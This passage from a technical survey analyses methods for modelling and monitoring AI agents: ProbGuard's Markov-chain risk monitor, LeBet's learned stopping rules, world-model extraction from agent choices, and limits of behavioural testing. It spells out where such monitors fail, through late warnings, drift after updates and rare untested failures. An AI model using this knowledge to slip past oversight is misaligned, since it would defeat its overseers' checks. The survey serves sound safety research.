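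In all seven Atari games they tested, they could remove every decision point in this way without lowering the score. A fixed list of actions was therefore enough for every game, including Pong, where Koul and colleagues had found that the current screen was enough. These findings are compatible because these versions of the games contain no randomness. If every game unfolds in the same way, the number of steps played gives as much information as the screen. The fixed list is simpler than the original machine, but it no longer describes what the network does, only what would have been enough to win.

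The results were different in tasks with randomness. For cart-pole, the pruned machine has two decision points, and its rules are easy to state. For instance, it keeps pushing left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right. For a simulated moon landing, one machine still had 184 decision points and nearly 1,400 states after pruning, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe it concisely. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs had few states in common. This may be a fault of the method, but Danesh and colleagues also consider that the networks may have stored many separate action patterns, in which case no small machine could describe them accurately.

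## Predicting unsafe behaviour with a Markov chain learned from logs

The state machines that Cho and colleagues build from logs show which activities can follow which, but not how likely the agent is to cause harm. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates that likelihood while the agent is working.

ProbGuard's example is a household robot that is boiling water for dinner when it gets a second request, such as fetching a parcel from the porch. The robot must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each step towards the porch is harmless, so a monitor that only checks for broken rules reacts after the ten minutes are over. ProbGuard learns from logs how often such situations lead to a broken rule, and intervenes early if the risk is too high.

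### Turning logs into a chain

An expert first writes down the concepts that the safety rule depends on. For the stove, these are "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". The abstraction function turns each detailed state into a symbolic state, which records whether each concept is true or false. In the unsafe symbolic state, the stove is on, the robot is not in the kitchen and the time limit has passed. For agents that do office work, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives examples such as whether a user has logged in, whether personal data has leaked and whether the agent has overspent its budget.

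The expert also rules out impossible transitions, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination. This preparation took 200 to 250 lines of code in each of the two areas that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested.

ProbGuard then builds a Markov chain by counting transitions. In the paper's example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, so this transition has a probability of 31/184, or 17%.

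### The chance of ever becoming unsafe

The reachability probability is the chance that the agent will ever reach a particular state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it, for example, to express the chance of eventually running out of fuel.

Suppose the logs contain ten visits to the robot's current state. It finished the task safely after eight of them, entered the unsafe state after one and stayed where it was after one. The chance x of ever becoming unsafe is the chance of doing so in the next step, plus the chance of staying put and facing the same risk again:

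x = 0.1 + 0.1x, so x = 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9

Staying put only delays the outcome. Of the nine visits on which the robot moved on, one ended in the unsafe state.

In a larger chain, every state has an equation of this kind:

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × x(s′)

Here x is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for states from which the agent can't reach an unsafe one. PRISM, a standard program for analysing such chains, solves all the equations together.

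ProbGuard intervenes when the chance of staying safe, 1 − x, falls below a threshold θ. In the example, that chance is 8/9, or about 0.89, so it intervenes at θ = 0.9 but not at θ = 0.85. It can halt the agent or add an alert to the agent's prompt with the safety rule, the current symbolic state and the risky transition. The agent may ignore the alert.

### Transitions that the logs never show

If the robot never entered the unsafe state in ten visits, plain counting gives that transition a probability of zero. ProbGuard avoids this with smoothing. It adds one to the counts, as Cho and colleagues do in their forecasts, but only for transitions that the expert considers possible:

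P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k)

n(s, s′) is how often s′ followed s, n(s) is the total for s, and k is the number of possible transitions from s. The table shows the effect on a state with the same three possible transitions as before:

| Finished safely | Became unsafe | Stayed put | Risk without smoothing | Risk with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1/9 = 11% | 2/11 = 18% |
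| 9 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1/11 = 9% |
| 900 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 1/902 = 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8/9 = 89% | 9/11 = 82% |

In the first row, smoothing lowers the chance of staying safe from 0.89 to 0.82, which is enough to trigger a warning at θ = 0.85. With a hundred times as much data, the added counts hardly matter. Smoothing pulls all the probabilities towards one another, so it can also make a dangerous state look safer, as it does in the last row.

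Smoothing also can't restore a transition that the expert has wrongly ruled out, or add a missing state. The text defines the chain over all combinations of concepts, but the printed algorithm includes only states that appear in the logs. If the implementation followed the algorithm, the chain would omit any unsafe state that was never logged.

### Warnings in simulated driving

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a simulator on Apollo, driving software that combines neural networks with hand-written rules. ProbGuard needs only a record of the states, so it can be used on Apollo even though Apollo isn't a language-model agent. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light if the road is clear. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the chain's states, so that missing the deadline becomes an unsafe state.

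The table gives the average time between the first warning and the violation in seven scenarios, in seconds:

| Scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, first situation | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Collision during a left turn | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Red light, second situation | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, third situation | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
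| Collision, another situation | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarms in safe runs* | *0%* | *75%* | *100%* |

The longest warning, almost 39 seconds, requires a threshold at which every safe run also set off an alarm. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. One of these warnings came only 0.01 seconds before, which is too short to finish a check that takes about 0.1 seconds. The researchers also suggest checking only every tenth control cycle to save time, but the wait between checks could take up all the warning time in the other two scenarios. The paper doesn't give the number of safe runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 0% false-alarm rate is.

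The paper compares ProbGuard with REDriver, which measures how far quantities such as speed and distance are from breaking a rule. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver's least sensitive setting in six of the seven scenarios, but earlier than its most sensitive setting in only two. The paper doesn't report REDriver's false alarms, so we can't tell which is better at the same false-alarm rate.

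### Accidents prevented and tasks lost

The second test used a simulated household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older small language model. For each task, the researchers learned a chain from 30 runs. They tried several thresholds for halting the agent, and one for sending it an alert. The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows how many runs would be unsafe if someone cancelled runs at random until the same share of tasks was completed:

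| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 40.6% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.2% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Alert, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 32.7% |

The strictest halting rule cut unsafe runs by 94%, but it cut completed tasks by 82%, and much of its benefit came from the agent doing less. The alert cut unsafe runs by 65% but kept 80% of the completed tasks, which suggests that the agent often found a safer way to continue. The paper doesn't test a general reminder to be careful, so some of the improvement may not depend on the chain's predictions.

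The monitor adds little delay because ProbGuard calculates the risk for every symbolic state in advance. Looking up the risk takes 5 to 8 milliseconds for small chains and less than 50 for chains with 32 states, compared with 430 for a fresh calculation.

### What the statistical guarantee requires

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that with enough logs, the estimated probability of staying safe is close to the true one:

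P(|estimated − true| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. For the household chains, this takes between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The researchers used 30, so the guarantee doesn't apply to any of their results. They chose 30 to test whether the monitor is useful with a realistic amount of data.

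The simpler case of estimating a single proportion by counting independent runs gives an idea of the uncertainty. A standard formula requires ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs, which is 185 for the same ε and δ. With 30 runs, the margin is 25 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 30%.

The driving chains need even more data because the car stays in the same symbolic state in over 99.9% of steps. Suppose it stays put in 99.9% of steps, finishes safely in 0.09% and crashes in 0.01%. The risk of ever crashing is then 10%. If finishing and crashing are instead estimated at 0.08% and 0.02%, the estimated risk doubles to 20%, although each estimate is off by only one step in 10,000. Smoothing requires an impractical number of traces, so the researchers turned it off for driving. Without it, they needed between 185 and 1,016 traces, but the chain gives zero probability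 to any transition missing from the logs.

The proof also assumes that the next symbolic state depends only on the current one, and that the logs come from the same agent and conditions as the runs to be monitored. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover errors caused by a poor choice of concepts.

### When one state covers different risks

Suppose the robot has left the kitchen with the stove on. It will break the ten-minute rule on 2% of trips to fetch a parcel and 40% of trips to carry in the groceries. The three concepts don't distinguish these errands, so both have the same symbolic state. If the logs contain equal numbers of each, the chain gives a risk of 21%, which is wrong for both. At θ = 0.7 the monitor gives no warning on any trip, although it should warn about the groceries. At θ = 0.9 it warns on every trip, including those for parcels. As with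 PCML's averages, more data would not correct this. If nine trips in ten were for parcels, the chain would give a risk of 5.8%.

The expert can fix this by adding the concept "the robot is carrying groceries". But each new concept can double the number of states. With ten concepts, there could be more states than the 600 steps in 30 traces of 20 steps, so many states would have little or no data. Risk estimates for these states would be unreliable. If a state occurs once in the logs and the robot then finished safely, plain counting gives a risk of zero, while smoothing with three possible transitions gives 1/3.

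The chain is much less useful without suitable concepts. Cho and colleagues applied their own version of ProbGuard to general language-model logs, where no expert had defined safety concepts, and used the agent's latest activity as the state. Its AUROC for predicting failed runs was only between 0.53 and 0.72. On SWE-agent, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.80 for the method Cho and colleagues proposed. This comparison puts ProbGuard at a disadvantage, because the proposed method also used message lengths and errors, and because a failed task is not the same as a safety violation. *SafetyDrift* (2026) adapts the Markov approach to language-model agents by modelling only what their visible actions mean for safety.

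### Short rules with a limit on false alarms

An operator may care less about the exact risk than about how often the monitor stops a run that would have succeeded. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LeBet, a method that learns short rules and limits such false alarms. LeBet needs logs of complete runs, each labelled according to whether intervention was necessary.

The rules combine simple conditions, such as "the last tool call failed". A rule fires at a given step if all its conditions are true, and the monitor fires if at least one rule does (an OR-of-AND structure). A language model suggested types of condition, and Chen and colleagues produced 5,356 conditions from these by varying the thresholds and time windows and adding negations. A search then adds and removes conditions to find rules that fire much more often in failed runs than in successful ones.

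A single firing isn't enough to stop a run, because successful runs also contain errors. LeBet collects evidence in the way a gambler builds up winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at every step that the monitor will fire. After t steps, the gambler has

E = ∏ exp(λX) / (1 − p + p × exp(λ))

X is 1 if the monitor fires at that step and 0 otherwise, p is the firing rate at which the bet is fair, and λ sets the size of the bet. In the experiment, p was 0.78 and λ about 0.33. Each firing then raises the gambler's money by 6.5% and each silent step cuts it by 23%, so one silent step cancels about four firings. LeBet stops the run when the gambler reaches 100 units, which takes 73 steps if the monitor fires every time.

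If the chance of firing never exceeds 78%, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the probability of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1 in 100. Some successful runs will fire more often than that. If they make up at most 10% of successful runs, the false-alarm rate is at most 10% + 1% = 11%.

This limit holds for rules chosen in advance, but LeBet learns its rules from the data and may fit chance patterns. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a looser limit for learned rules under two assumptions. First, new runs must not differ systematically from the training runs with the same label. Second, swapping some training runs for others must rarely change the firing rates by much. They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, but Lean can't check whether the assumptions hold for a real agent.

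Chen and colleagues don't calculate this limit for their experiment, in which only 34 of the training runs succeeded. With so few, their simplified formula gives a limit of at least 36% at 95% confidence, even if the second assumption holds perfectly.

### What LeBet learned about a coding agent

The experiment used 300 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark and an agent built on the small language model Ministral 3 8B. LeBet learned from 180 runs. In the other 120, it stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. This reduced the use of tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) by 34%. Of the runs allowed to finish, 21.6% succeeded, compared with 18.3% of runs without the monitor.

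The monitor stopped 30% of the failing runs and 13.6% of the successful ones. This difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18 in Fisher's exact test), so the monitor may not be able to tell the two kinds of run apart. Because there were only 22 successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. The experiment also has no comparison with a simple limit on the number of steps, which might save as many tokens.

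The learned monitor has seven rules, of which five have one condition, one has two and one has three. Some are easy to understand, such as the one that fires when at least eight repeated actions have failed in the last 50 steps. Others are short but puzzling. One fires when fewer than 32 repeated actions have failed so far and the agent repeated fewer than two actions in its first 50 steps, which seems to describe an agent that is doing well.

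This rule contributed to a false alarm. The agent had already changed the file permissions it was supposed to fix, and was searching the documentation when LeBet stopped it at step 73. In another run, LeBet correctly stopped an agent that kept trying the same impossible edit. The monitor had fired at every step of both runs, so the evidence against them was identical. An operator could see which rules had fired, but those rules would not give a convincing reason to stop the first run.

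LeBet is also too slow for some kinds of harm. In the experiment it couldn't intervene before step 50, which is acceptable for saving tokens but not for an agent that might delete a database at step 5. ProbGuard can warn at any step, as long as an expert has defined the danger in advance.

### When the agent or its tasks change

A policy and an environment together determine the Markov chain (Gross et al., 2026, *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*). Changing the language model, the kitchen or the kind of errand can therefore make the learned probabilities wrong. Suppose an update makes the robot in the first example become unsafe after three in ten visits instead of one in ten. ProbGuard would still report a risk of 1/9, because Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collect the logs before deployment and don't update the chain afterwards. LeBet's limit on false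 alarms would no longer apply either, since the new runs would differ systematically from the old ones.

An operator can look for such changes by comparing predictions with results. If the chain gives a risk of 1/9, about 11 in 100 visits should end badly, and 25 would be strong evidence that the chain is out of date. But this comparison requires many visits, and if the bad outcome is a serious accident, even one accident is unacceptable. It is safer to collect new logs in a simulator after every update, or to retest the agent directly using methods for reassessing changed agents.

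The monitor also changes the agent's behaviour. The original logs come from runs without alerts, so the chain doesn't describe what the agent does after it receives one. If the operator relearns the chain from monitored runs, and alerts prevented most accidents in a dangerous state, the new logs will contain few accidents there and the new chain will rate the state as safe. The monitor would then stop sending the alerts that prevented those accidents. To avoid this, the operator has to record every intervention and separate runs with alerts from runs without them.

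## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about an agent's world model

A world model describes only the environment, whereas a Markov chain learned from logs also reflects the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an observer can work out how the environment behaves from the agent's choices, without watching the environment or inspecting the agent.

Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case by deriving a world model from a policy and its goals.

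### Which environments and agents the theorem covers

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must see the whole state. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. The maze fails this last condition, because a robot that has picked up the key can never return to a state without it. Any environment in which something can break permanently also fails it, although safety checks are often about irreversible damage.

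The agent must accept goals. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either in the next step or eventually. A goal made of n such sub-goals in a fixed order has depth n, and a composite goal lets the agent choose between several of these sequences. For every composite goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

The failure rate δ measures the agent's regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem also assumes a deterministic policy, but makes no other assumptions about how the agent works or how it was trained.

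The policy then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a true probability of 0.9, this gives:

| Goal depth n | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 101 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Making the goals a hundred times as deep reduces the bound to a tenth of its size. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode an accurate model if it maintains that rate on very long tasks.

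The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be almost 0.005, which is nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the conditions without having learned anything about a one-in-a-thousand accident.

### Reading a probability from a choice

The proof includes an algorithm that makes the agent choose between two bets. For example, suppose a robot's wheels slip one time in ten, and it moves in a corridor where it can always drive back to where it started. An observer who wants to know the probability that "forward" works in a certain cell gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can either turn left and then have at most k successes in ten attempts at "forward" from that cell, or turn right and then have more than k. The turn serves only to show which option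 the robot has chosen, so the observer needs only the first action.

The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | right |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | right |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | left |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | left |

The observer raises k until the robot switches from right to left, which a perfect robot does at k = 9. The estimate is then (9 − ½) / 10 = 0.85, compared with the true value of 0.9. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at k = 90 and the estimate is 0.895. Deeper goals give better estimates because they allow more attempts. Each attempt consists of two sub-goals, returning to the cell and getting the right outcome, and the first turn adds one more, so ten attempts need a goal of depth 21.

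A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point. At k = 9, the worse option has more than half the chance of the better one, so a robot with δ = 0.5 may choose either. If it switches only at k = 10, the estimate is 0.95. A robot with δ = 0.1 must choose the better option throughout the table.

To recover the whole world model, the observer repeats this for every combination of state, action and outcome. An environment the size of the maze has 216 × 4 × 216 = 186,624 combinations. The agent must also understand unusual goals. The choice between "at most eight" and "more than eight" successes covers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of successes and failures when written out in full. Other researchers have built agents that accept goals in this kind of logical notation, but Richens and colleagues leave tests on them to future work.

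They also give a simpler algorithm with a weaker guarantee, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The slipping robot should prefer two slips in a row (1%) to fifty successes in a row (0.5%), but it should prefer fifty successes to three slips in a row (0.1%). The observer can use the point where the robot's preference switches to estimate its chance of success at 0.894.

### Why one-step goals reveal so little

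The theorem gives no useful bound for n = 1, where the agent is myopic, meaning that its goals all have to come true immediately after its first action. A second theorem shows that no other method could provide a useful bound for such agents.

Suppose such an agent has one press to turn on a lamp, using either of two buttons, and it presses the left one. This choice is optimal whether both buttons work 90% of the time or both work 10% of the time. We can infer at most that the left button is no worse than the right one, because the agent can choose the best action without knowing how good it is.

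The algorithm avoids this problem by tying the agent's first action to a bet on what happens later. This requires at least two sub-goals, one for the action and one for the outcome, so an observer can't use this method on a myopic agent.

### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any given state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error of the recovered probabilities:

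| Steps of exploration | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Goals deeper than 50 hardly helped. The remaining error probably comes from the agents, not the algorithm. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. If each pair has five equally likely outcomes, the frequencies the agent observes will differ from the true probabilities by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error in the table.

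Every agent failed completely on some goals, so its worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The algorithm still worked because the agents' average failure rate was low.

The agents were also model-based, meaning that each one estimated the transition probabilities from its exploration and used them to plan. The algorithm had no access to these estimates, but the experiment shows only that it can recover a model from agents built to have one. The more surprising claim, that competent agents without an explicit model also encode one, rests on the proof.

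Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the encoded model, for example to plan. The model may also be wrong. If an agent acts competently according to a mistaken model, the algorithm returns that mistaken model. An observer therefore needs separate evidence that the agent succeeds in the real environment before treating the result as a description of that environment.

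### Agents that choose at random

Language-model agents usually don't have deterministic policies. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments the agent sees only partly. For random choices, the failure rate must be below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing.

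The error bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent. With ten attempts, δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.9, it is 0.27 rather than 0.10. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for the proof, so the agent doesn't have to be competent at the very large composite goals used in the original version.

### Predicting a choice after the environment changes

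An accurate model of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not predict what the agent will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can predict under favourable assumptions. They assume that the agent has a causal world model and always chooses the decision with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that the model is correct about the effects of every decision in the training environment, a condition they call grounding.

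Their simplest example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which is either good or poor, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell which type a patient is. In training, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1.

Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two causal models that agree completely about the training environment but not about the new one:

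| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Cured in training by | Cured with second drug, model A | Cured with second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | poor | 1 | neither | 0 |
| 3 | poor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | good | both | both | both |
| 5 | poor | neither | 1 | 0 |

In model A, treatment 1 cures 80% of patients who take the drug and treatment 0 cures 20%. In model B, treatment 1 cures 40% and treatment 0 cures 80%. An AI with model A would keep using treatment 1, while one with model B would switch to treatment 0. The AI's training behaviour does not show which model it has.

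The observer can still put limits on treatment 1's overall advantage. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who already had good blood pressure. Of these two types, treatment 1 cures one more type than treatment 0, which gives it an advantage of 20 percentage points in the whole population. The other three types make up 60% of patients, and the drug could make treatment 1 better or worse for all of them. The overall advantage therefore lies between 20 − 60 = −40 and 20 + 60 = 80 points. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

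The lower end of the range is

P₁(good, cured) + P₀(good, not cured) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities in training under treatments 1 and 0. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure in training and responded to the treatments the same way as types 1 and 4, the lower end would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35. The observer could then be certain that the AI would stay with treatment 1. In this example, the observer can make such a prediction once more than two-thirds of the training patients have good blood pressure. In general, behaviour in training reveals more about a new environment the more common the new conditions were in training.

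If the observer knows only that the cause of blood pressure has changed, but not how, they cannot rule out any decision by the AI, whatever it did in training. They can narrow down the models the AI might have by using partial information about the change, observations from several environments, or knowledge of which hidden causes are possible.

Bellot and colleagues also examine whether behaviour reveals what an AI believes about the fairness and harm of its decisions. They count a decision as fair if a patient would have had the same expected outcome as a member of another group. Training behaviour never shows whether the AI believes this. Harm is easier to limit. Treatment 0 cures 40% of patients and treatment 1 fails to cure 40%, so the AI may believe that choosing treatment 1 costs anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients a cure they would otherwise have had. (The printed formula gives the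 same range here, but it can't be right in general, because it would put the harm at 100% if both treatments always worked.)

These results are compatible with the extraction theorem. If giving the second drug had been one of the AI's own actions in training, the extraction algorithm could have recovered its effects. But the drug is an outside intervention, and transition probabilities don't always show which of two related quantities causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

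### Valid turns on an impossible map

A neural network can make good predictions without a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always proposed a next turn that the real streets allow. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the proposed routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some running in impossible directions or passing over other streets.

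A test of single turns is easy to pass because most junctions allow many legal turns. The researchers added a stricter test based on the theory of state machines. It checks whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same junction, and different continuations after routes to different junctions. The networks often failed this test. They also navigated poorly when the researchers forced them to take detours, although a network trained on random routes did much better than those trained on efficient routes.

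Bellot and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that language models have world models, but its main findings support a more sceptical view. The findings don't contradict the extraction theorem, because a network that gets lost after a detour fails at goals that a competent driver would achieve, and so doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a network trained on simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its predictions didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. Both studies used networks trained for a single task, so they don't show how coherent the world models of general-purpose agents are.

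### Goals and errors can explain the same behaviour

The extraction algorithm requires a known goal, and Bellot and colleagues' basic results assume that the observer can see what the agent is trying to maximise. Without this knowledge, the observer has to infer the goal and the agent's errors together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even if they know the entire policy and prefer the simplest explanation.

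Different combinations of a goal and a way of planning can produce the same policy. The maze robot that keeps pushing at the locked door may want to reach G and plan badly, may want to push at the door and plan perfectly, or may want to avoid the door and always choose the worst action for its goal.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Suppose the shortest description of the robot's policy takes 1,000 bits. An observer can always say that the robot wants to do exactly what it does and plans perfectly, which takes only a few bits more than the policy. No other explanation can be much shorter, because any goal and way of planning that produce the policy also describe it. The sensible explanation may be longer, since it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. The description-length formula for choosing between programs doesn't help here, because all these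 explanations predict the same actions.

The usual reply is that observers rarely start without assumptions. A developer knows which results earned rewards in training, and can assume that the agent is at least fairly good at getting them. Bellot and colleagues show how such an assumption restores some information. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the recorded cure, but counts at least 90% of cured patients as healthy. The advantage it sees in treatment 1 can then be no lower than −64 points, compared with −40 if its goal is the recorded cure. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the recorded cure, the lower limit is −100 points, which is uninformative because it is the lowest possible value.

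Learning an agent's errors from data is harder. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated agent plans, including its biases. This could estimate the agent's goals better than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with a learned one introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

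The reply makes Armstrong and Mindermann's argument matter less in practice, but the argument is still valid. An observer who assumes an agent is somewhat competent can infer its goals from its behaviour, but can't then use the same behaviour as evidence that the agent is competent.

### What a finite set of tests can justify

An observer could try to check an agent's competence by testing it. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026) distinguishes claims about average performance from claims about every case.

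Average performance is easier to estimate. If the tests are randomly sampled from the situations the agent will face, the number of tests needed depends on the required precision, not on how the agent works. With several environments, it also depends on how much they overlap. Suppose a household robot fetches parcels on 80% of its errands in one home and 20% in another, and groceries on the rest. A tester can run equal numbers of both errands and reweight the results for each home. For the first home, each parcel test counts 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times and each groceries test counts 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times. For the second home, the weights are swapped.

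The cost of sharing tests depends on how far each environment p is from the shared test distribution q:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ (p(z) − q(z))² / q(z)

The sum is over all situations z. For the two homes, the sum is 0.3² / 0.5 + 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.36. The sample size grows in proportion to 1 plus this sum, so testing both homes with shared samples takes about 1.36 times as many tests as testing one home, apart from a factor that rises slowly with the number of environments. If the environments have nothing in common, each one needs its own tests.

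The formula also requires that every situation in the new environment has some chance of appearing in the tests. The medical AI does not meet this condition because patients of types 2, 3 and 5 never have good blood pressure in training. No number of training cases can therefore show how well the treatments work for these patients once they take the drug.

Claims about every case are much harder to support. Suppose an agent must follow a rule in all combinations of 30 yes-or-no conditions, which is 2³⁰ or about 1.07 billion cases. One agent never breaks the rule. Another breaks it in a block of 201 neighbouring cases, and the tester doesn't know where the block is. Even 1.3 million tests, each chosen using the results of earlier ones, would miss the block at least three times in four. The tester then can't tell the two agents apart. This can happen even if the second agent is simple, since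 a very short program can check whether a case lies within the block.

Such an agent fails in about two cases in ten million, which hardly affects its average performance. These failures still matter if one of them is disastrous or if someone deliberately looks for them.

A tester can be more certain about an agent's model when they know that its errors can't be confined to a small set of cases. Suppose the correct answer depends on whether an even or odd number of certain conditions hold, and the tester knows that the agent uses a rule of this type but not whether it uses the right conditions. Any wrong rule then gives the wrong answer in exactly half of all cases, so 20 random tests would miss the mistake only about one time in a million.

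The extraction theorem relies on a similar link between tested and untested cases, because it assumes that the agent is competent at every goal the algorithm uses. A tester could measure the success rate for each of these goals in a small environment, but in a large one, testing a sample of goals can show only that the average failure rate is low. A low average failure rate was enough for accurate recovery in the 20-state experiment, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be enough in general.

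## How faithfulness and comprehensibility trade off

The eight methods need different kinds of access to the agent and produce different kinds of model, and their developers checked them in different ways:

| Method | Access needed | Form of model | Measure of faithfulness | Test with people | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaML | simulator, chosen tests | preconditions and effects | share of observed transitions that fit | 108 people answered questions about Link | describing what an agent can do |
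| PCML | simulator, chosen tests | conditions with outcomes and probabilities | variational distance | none | planning, assessment |
| Sreedharan and colleagues' method | simulator, labelled example states | one precondition or a few costs | recovery of the expected cause | choosing between explanations, playing Sokoban | answering "why not this plan?" |
| VIPER | the agent's action and reward estimates in any state | decision tree | score when the tree is in control | none | proofs about the tree |
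| ROTE | one trace | Python programs | share of later actions predicted | none with the programs | prediction |
| Cho and colleagues' method | logs | state machine | fitness and precision | none | describing and monitoring runs |
| ProbGuard | logs, an expert's concepts | Markov chain | gap between estimated and true risk | none | early warnings |
| Richens and colleagues' algorithm | the agent's choices under set goals | transition probabilities | error in the probabilities | none | inferring how the environment behaves |

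Researchers have tested only two of the methods by having people use what the method learned. The measures of faithfulness also differ too much to rank the methods. Cho and colleagues' state machines have a fitness of at least 0.997 and ROTE predicts 54% of the household agents' next tools, but fitness measures how well a machine follows a log, which is much easier than predicting the next step. Measuring how much faithfulness is lost by making a model readable requires varying the model's size while keeping the agent and the measure the same.

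### The best model of a given size

For a fixed agent, vocabulary and measure, the best faithfulness attainable within a size limit k is

F(k) = max { faithfulness(m) : size(m) ≤ k }

Take the maze robot from the introduction, count size in rules, and use the fidelity score on the robot's usual trip. With one rule, the best model is "go forward", which matches 18 of the 20 steps. A rule for one of the two junctions raises this to 19, and a rule for the other junction raises it to 20:

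| Size limit k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fidelity F(k) | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

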